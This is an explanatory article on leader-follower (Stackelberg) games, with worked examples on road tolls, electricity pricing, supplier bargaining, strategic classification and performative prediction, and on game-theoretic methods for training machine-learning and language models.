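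The toll of 2 reflects the delay that drivers cause each other. With 60 drivers on the toll road, one more driver delays each of them by 0.1, or 6 in total. On the free road, one more driver delays each of the 40 others by 0.1, or 4 in total. The toll equals the difference. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing, and under standard assumptions it minimizes total travel time if an authority can apply it to every road.

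Even this toll leaves drivers worse off unless they get the money back. Each driver now bears a cost of 8 in time and tolls, compared with 7 before. If the authority returns the 120 it collects in equal shares, the cost falls to 6.8 and everybody gains. Returning the revenue from a toll of 7 would still leave each driver with a cost of 8.05.

A good congestion toll may raise almost no money. Zhu and Boedecker solved a small invented network in which a central link draws drivers onto a route that slows everyone down. A toll of 2.03 on the link moved nearly all the traffic off it, which cut total travel time from 59.89 to 48.18, close to the lowest possible. An operator paid from tolls would not choose that price, because so few drivers would pay it.

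### Toll lanes on a California highway

Zhang, Yang and Wu (2024), in *Designing High-Occupancy Toll Lanes*, compared these objectives using data from Interstate 880 in California. One of the four lanes is open to cars with enough passengers and to other cars for a toll. Travelers in the model can pay, share a car or use the ordinary lanes, and they differ in how much they value time and dislike sharing. Zhang and colleagues estimated the mix of travelers from road sensors, past tolls and passenger counts, choosing the mix whose predicted traffic came closest to the observed traffic. They then tried tolls from $0 to $7 in steps of 50 cents. For 5 to 6 pm, the results were:

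| Road segment | Average actual toll | Toll that minimizes travelers' time | Toll that maximizes revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Mall | $1.10 | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| Mowry | $2.20 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Decoto | $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Whipple | $4.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Hesperian | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1.50 |

At Hesperian, the busiest segment, the revenue toll is far below the congestion toll, the opposite of the two-road example. The results differ because a high toll here leads people to share cars, which reduces traffic but brings in no money. The zero toll at Auto Mall may work like the subsidy on road B. Travelers decide whether to share before they set out, so a free first segment could encourage more of them to drive alone and pay tolls on later segments.

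Zhang and colleagues forecast that the best tolls would cut travel time by up to 30–40% and raise revenue by up to 2,500%, depending on the hour. The revenue figure is questionable because the estimates come from behavior at the actual tolls, and some of the proposed tolls are far lower. At those tolls, the forecast relies on assumed preferences with the least data to check them. The conclusion that the two objectives conflict mainly in the evening rush hour seems safer, since it depends less on exact numbers.

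### Electricity prices that change by the hour

A grid operator can use prices to shift electricity demand away from busy hours. Suppose a group of households uses 10 units in the evening and 4 at night, on a line that can carry 8. The operator leads by announcing an extra charge of d per evening unit. The households follow by moving x units to the night, which saves them dx but causes inconvenience worth x²/2. They choose x = d, so a charge of 2 moves 2 units and removes the overload.

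The result depends on the shape of the inconvenience cost. If moving each unit costs the homes 2, they move nothing when the charge is below 2 and all 10 units when it is above 2, so the line has to carry 14 units at night. At exactly 2 the homes are indifferent, and this charge appears to be a perfect solution in the strong version because it assumes that they move between 2 and 4 units. An operator who relied on that assumption could shift the overload to another hour.

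Rahimi Baghbadorani, Nikseresht and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Congestion Pricing in Distribution Networks via a Convex-Analytic Bilevel Reformulation*, simulated a larger version. The operator sets 24 hourly adjustments to the electricity price, each between −40 and 80 euros per megawatt-hour and the same for everyone. Eight energy hubs, each representing a group of customers, respond by rescheduling flexible demand, batteries and small generators to minimize their own costs. The team ran this on two standard test networks, with most line limits set low enough to cause overloads:

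| Total overload across lines and hours (MW) | 13-node network | 34-node network |
|---|---|---|
| No price adjustment | 16.79 | 35.58 |
| Standard KKT method, stopped after an hour | 2.61 | 4.38 |
| New method | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| Direct control of every hub | 0 | 0 |

The new method cut the overload by 96.89% and 96.45%, and took 12 and 15 minutes. The timing of electricity use mattered more than the total. On the larger network, both pricing methods resulted in the same energy use from the grid, but the new one left 71% less overload.

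The method measures how far a hub's schedule is from a best response. If φ(x) is the hub's cost of schedule x before prices and λ is the price, the gap is

φ(x) + λx − (the lowest value of φ(z) + λz over all schedules z).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only for a best response. In the example with the homes, it equals (x − d)²/2. The method adds a penalty for this gap to the operator's objective, which avoids complementarity conditions and the constant M. The only nonconvex part left is the product λx, which equals (x + λ)²/4 − (x − λ)²/4. Replacing the subtracted square with a straight-line approximation gives a convex problem, and the method solves a series of such problems.

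The final gaps were below 10⁻¹², so the schedules were best responses to the prices. The prices may not be the best possible, because the method can stop at a local solution. The comparison with the KKT method is also limited, because the two methods solved different problems, with linear hub costs in the KKT runs and quadratic hub costs in the new method.

Field trials offer some evidence of whether customers would respond as the model assumes, which a simulation can't show. In California's Statewide Pricing Pilot of 2003 and 2004, households cut their peak use by about 13% on days when the peak price was several times the usual one. The model assumes that hubs can reschedule at most about 9% of their load, which looks modest by comparison. But the high California price applied on only a few days a year, while the simulated prices change every day and are less extreme. The pilot also provides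 little evidence about batteries and local generators. The 97% figure is best read as what prices could achieve if the hubs' costs were known.

### When the two sides bargain instead

A toll operator can post a price without negotiating because a single driver has little to withhold. If one of the 100 drivers on the first toll road stays away, the operator loses 4 of its 400 in revenue. The manufacturer, however, loses all its sales if the retailer refuses to deal, so it may have to negotiate. The same electricity supplier may act as a leader toward households but negotiate with a large factory.

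With two large firms, it may not even be clear which one leads. A supermarket chain could commit to its margin first and leave the manufacturer to respond:

| Arrangement | Wholesale price | Retail price | Manufacturer's profit | Retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer leads | 6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Both fix their margins at once | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Retailer leads | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
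| Wholesale price of zero and a fee of F | 0 | 6 | F | 36 − F |

Past dealings can show which model fits. If a firm charges everyone a published price and keeps to it when a customer refuses, it is acting as a leader. If refusals bring new offers and similar customers end up paying different prices, the firm hasn't committed to a price, and a bargaining model fits better.

Bargaining is also more likely when both sides can gain from a better contract, as they can here by agreeing on a fee. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution splits the gain equally when the parties can freely pay each other. If the firms would earn nothing without a deal, each gets 18 and the fee is 18. If they would otherwise go back to a wholesale price of 6, they split the extra 9, so the manufacturer gets 22.5 and the retailer 13.5. This second split still depends on the Stackelberg model, which predicts what each firm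 would earn if the talks failed.

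## Setting decision rules that people adapt to

A bank that publishes its credit-scoring rule is a leader, much like a seller who posts a price. It commits to the rule, and applicants then decide how much effort to put into meeting it. The bank gains nothing from that effort. It wants to know who will repay, and applicants who work on their scores can make those scores worse predictors of repayment. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

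*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school then admits children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

### How far an applicant will move

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game. The institution publishes a rule f that gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), and ends up with

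f(y) − c(x, y).

The institution's payoff is the share of its decisions that are correct for the applicants' original features. An applicant the rule already accepts has no reason to move. Acceptance raises a rejected applicant's payoff, before the cost of moving, from −1 to 1, so that applicant moves only if some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach.

Suppose applicants' original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those with 5 or more are qualified. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming better qualified, but each extra point takes one unit of effort, and admission is worth two units to them. With a threshold of s, everyone whose original score is above s − 2 gets in.

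| Threshold | Who gets in | Wrong decisions | Average cost for a qualified applicant to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 3 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | Above 4 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | Above 5 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 8 | Above 6 | 10% | 0.9 |

A threshold of 5 would sort applicants correctly if nobody responded to it. Since applicants will pay for up to two extra points, the institution does best to raise the threshold to 7. Unqualified applicants then find it too expensive to reach, and qualified applicants who start between 5 and 7 pay to get in.

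The same idea works with many features if the cost of changing them is separable, which roughly means that each set of features has a score and the cost of moving to a higher-scoring set is the difference between the two scores. Every applicant who moves can then choose the accepted features with the lowest score, so the institution only has to choose a threshold score. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal threshold from past examples. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) studies people who choose whether to comply with a standard, and finds that the best rules are simple there too, although two cutoffs sometimes deter imitation better than one.

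Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features, such as the number of web links, and roughly estimated how hard each would be for a spammer to change. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard linear support vector machine, even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates were partly wrong. The team computed the spammers' responses from a formula, so the test can't show how real spammers would have reacted.

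Institutions often keep their rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In the worst case, the institution makes several times as many mistakes as it would if it revealed the rule.

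### When the extra points are real

The higher threshold is right only if raising a score doesn't change an applicant's true quality. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by learning, so that anyone who reaches 5 is qualified. With a threshold of 5, applicants who start between 3 and 5 learn enough to become qualified, which raises the qualified share from 50% to 70%, while a threshold of 7 leaves it at 50%. Both rules classify every applicant's final qualifications correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not show that the threshold of 5 is better.

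Applicants bunch at the threshold in either case, so we can't tell from their scores which case applies. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) explains the distinction in causal terms. A software company might favor job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without gaining skill. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average change in true quality that a rule causes, and call the response gaming if that change is zero or negative.

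Restricting a rule to features that cause quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for encouraging improvement. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, practice improves skill, skill improves a test score, and the rule uses only the score. The score doesn't cause skill, but the rule still encourages improvement if practice makes a higher score easier to get. If practice and working directly on the score compete for the same time, the rule can lower skill instead.

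Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. An institution therefore can't get such a rule from past correlations alone. It may be able to learn from how people respond to its rules, as *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes. If the company starts rewarding contributions and its new hires contribute more but work no better, it has learned that contributions weren't the cause of good work.

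### Who pays for accuracy

In the first example, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 removes every mistake but imposes costs on qualified applicants. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified applicants of reaching the threshold the social burden. They proved that any threshold that makes an institution more accurate than the threshold that ignores gaming also raises the social burden. This holds when an applicant's cost increases with the improvement in their apparent chance of being qualified. The Stackelberg optimum has the highest burden of any threshold worth considering, since a higher threshold would hurt both the institution and the applicants.

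The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same spread of scores and the same standard for being qualified, but pays 2 per point instead of 1, perhaps because its members can't afford tutors. These applicants will raise their scores by at most one point.

| Threshold | Burden, first group | Burden, second group | Wrong decisions, first group | Wrong decisions, second group |
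|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10%, all unqualified people let in | 0% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0% | 10%, all qualified people kept out |

If the groups are equally large, both thresholds lead to wrong decisions in 5% of cases overall, so an institution that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either. But the higher threshold quadruples the burden on both groups and moves all the mistakes onto qualified people in the poorer group.

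Milli and colleagues recommend that institutions still account for gaming, but with a threshold between the two extremes that depends on how much the institution's mistakes matter compared with the burden on applicants. An institution could also lower the second group's costs, for example with free tutoring. If both groups paid 1 per point, a threshold of 7 would again classify everyone correctly, though qualified people would still bear a burden of 0.4.

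### Why retraining stops in the wrong place

Institutions rarely work out how people will respond to a rule before setting it. More often, they fit a rule to recent data, then refit it when it gets worse as people adapt. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyzed this repeated refitting in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Adapting to a rule to benefit from it is a special case of this influence.

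Suppose a streaming service chooses how much promotion, t, to give a series. Its loss is

t²/2 − tz,

where t²/2 is the cost of the promotion and z is a viewer's interest in the series. Promotion also makes viewers more interested, so the average of z is 1 + 0.25t.

To retrain, the service measures average interest, treats it as fixed, and minimizes its loss. If average interest is m, the best choice is t = m, so each round replaces t with 1 + 0.25t. Starting from no promotion, the service moves to 1, then 1.25, then about 1.31, and settles at 4/3. This process is alternating best response, as in Cournot's duopoly, and Perdomo and colleagues call the point where it settles performatively stable.

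A service that leads substitutes average interest into the loss first and minimizes

t²/2 − t(1 + 0.25t) = t²/4 − t,

which is lowest at t = 2. This is the performative optimum. In strategic classification, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, it is exactly the Stackelberg equilibrium.

| Promotion | Average interest | Loss | Next choice if the service retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
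| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | −0.89 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Retraining would move the service away from the optimum even if it started there. Given the data at t = 2, cutting promotion to 1.5 would appear to lower the loss to −1.125. But interest would then fall, and the actual loss would be about −0.94.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

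ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the rule, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward as the rule changes. β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the rule or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the streaming example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance shrinks to a quarter each time. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped.

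The assumptions fail, for example, when the response jumps suddenly. In an example from the same paper, the institution forecasts an outcome with a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, as might happen if drivers avoided a road whenever it was forecast to be busy. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although a constant forecast of one half would give the lowest squared error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

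Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable point and an optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If t must lie between 0 and 2, this limit is 1 in the streaming example, and the actual distance is 2/3. But a small difference in t can change the loss a lot. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the worst possible rule. For instance, suppose nobody is interested in the series unless the service promotes it, and average interest is 0.75t. Each round of retraining cuts promotion by a quarter, so promotion shrinks toward zero. The true loss is −t²/4, so any amount of promotion would be better than none.

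### Finding out whether people respond

An institution can test for such effects before choosing a method. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving different predictions to different groups and checking whether the groups' outcomes differ significantly. The test detected performative effects in many of their settings, but in others it included too few people to tell an effect from chance. In the streaming example, suppose viewers' interest has a standard deviation of 1 and the service compares two levels of promotion one unit apart. It would need about 250 viewers at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that samples may be scarce, or expensive or unethical to obtain, in fields such as palliative care.

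If the response is roughly linear, the same test also estimates its slope. The service could then calculate the optimum of 2 directly instead of retraining.

There is less evidence on whether people respond as precisely as the models assume. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, as evidence that people depart substantially from the rational response, and proposes a model based on how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) has language models play the applicants and compares their choices with the theoretical best response. This is an easy way to explore a rule before publishing it, but it is weak evidence about people, who have to spend their own effort or money to adapt.

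In the threshold example, a mistaken assumption about how applicants respond can eliminate the advantage of the higher threshold. If applicants moved by at most one point, a threshold of 7 would reject everyone who started between 5 and 6. Its error rate would be 10%, no better than that of a threshold of 5.

### The slower side leads

So far the institution has been the leader because it publishes the rule. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. If an email provider keeps a spam filter for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it, and the provider leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, because they must choose messages that will work after the filter reacts. This fits the definition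 of commitment used throughout, since the slower side's choice stays in place while the other responds.

Zrnic and colleagues mention drivers on ride-sharing platforms who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and return when fares have risen. Here the drivers are the leaders, and the platform, which sets the prices, is the follower.

An institution may gain by following. In a simple version of one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the institution predicts an outcome that equals an applicant's original feature, which averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Its prediction is θ times the feature it sees, and its loss is half the average squared error. Applicants want high predictions, and all of them can raise their feature by the same amount μ, up to 2. The institution's loss is then

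½[(1 − θ)² + θ²μ²],

and applicants raise their average prediction by θμ.

If the institution leads, applicants take any positive θ as fixed and raise the feature by the full 2, so the institution's best θ is 0.2. If the applicants lead, they know that the institution will respond with θ = 1/(1 + μ²). The more they raise the feature, the less the institution relies on it, so they stop at μ = 1.

| | Rise in the feature | θ | Institution's loss | Applicants' gain |
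|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both sides can do better when the applicants lead. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse with the applicants leading in their linear and logistic regression models. They also simulated the logistic model for 50,000 rounds, with the faster side updating 200 times per round. When applicants could move by up to 2 and 10% or 50% of them were positive cases, both sides did better with the applicants leading. With 90% positive cases, or a movement limit of 1, the order made no difference to the final result.

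Two features of the linear example limit what an institution can conclude from it. First, the prediction has no constant term. If the institution could subtract a constant, it would cancel a rise that is the same for everyone, and neither order of play would cause any loss. Second, the example treats the applicants as a single player. One applicant among thousands can't affect θ, and so has no reason to raise the feature by less than the full 2. Unless applicants can coordinate, as the drivers did, they will all raise it by 2, and a fast institution will have the same loss of 0.40 as a slow one.

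Zrnic and colleagues show that an institution that prefers to lead can slowly find its own optimum by publishing slightly altered rules, waiting for people to adapt to each, and moving in the direction that lowers its loss. Their upper bound on the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rules tried, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rules. For a lender that revises its rule every year, estimating the applicants' response directly is more realistic.

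### Training methods as leader-follower games

Both players can also be programs. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, Wang (2026) describes a controller that commits to a quality target and a subsidy for computing costs. A language-model agent then decides how much context, prompt detail and tool use to put into its next step. In a 300-step test, the controller cut the average amount of text processed by 17.4% compared with a cautious baseline, and the measured difference in quality was not statistically significant. Wang presents this setting as promising but not as an equilibrium, because the test didn't establish that the agent was best-responding.

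Some methods for training machine-learning models have the same structure. In adversarial training, a developer chooses a classifier that should still work when an attacker makes small changes to its inputs. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) treats the classifier as the leader's choice and the attacker's changes as the follower's response.

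The order of play can matter even though the game is zero-sum. Under the minimax theorem, the order doesn't matter if players can randomize, but training normally produces one fixed model. With fixed choices, a player is sure to get the same value by leading or following if the loss is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's choice, and the sets of choices meet some conditions. Neural network losses generally don't have this shape.

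Jin and colleagues give the example sin(x + y), where one player picks x to minimize the value and the other picks y to maximize it. Whoever moves second can set the value anywhere from −1 to 1, so it is 1 if x is chosen first and −1 if y is chosen first. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. If the player choosing x could draw it at random from a full cycle of the sine, the average value would be zero for any y, and the order would no longer matter.

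The leader's optimum can therefore look like a mistake if the other player is treated as fixed. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, the value is −x² + 5xy − y², and the player choosing x leads and wants it small. At x = y = 0, moving x in either direction would lower the value to −x² if y stayed at 0. But the follower would respond with y = 2.5x, which makes the value 5.25x², so the leader should stay at zero. Jin and colleagues showed that, under idealized settings, alternating gradient steps settle at local solutions of the sequential game, apart from some degenerate cases. These points need not be Nash equilibria.

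Developers also train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the usual method fits a score to these comparisons and trains the model to earn high scores. A score can't represent preferences that form a cycle. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

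In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) train a leader to write a first answer and a follower to write an answer that people would prefer to the first. The follower sees the leader's actual answer, not just its probability, so the leader gains nothing by randomizing. In the circular example, the follower replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A, so a user sees all three answers in three tries. A Nash equilibrium would give three random draws, which would include the user's favorite only 70% of the time.

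Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model with half a billion parameters, using preferences estimated from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated. They had the follower learn five times as fast as the leader, following the rule that the slower side leads. The follower's answers beat the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons, and the leader's answers roughly tied with those of a model trained toward the Nash equilibrium. When the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own answers, it won only 49.3% of the time, so the gain seems to come from training the follower to revise and not just from a second attempt. The preference model that guided the training also scored these comparisons, which probably inflates the result.

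In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model and a different judge, the follower's answers won 44.6% of comparisons on a standard chat benchmark, and the leader's won 35.0%. But the follower was less accurate than the leader (61.9% against 71.7%) at obeying instructions that a program could check.
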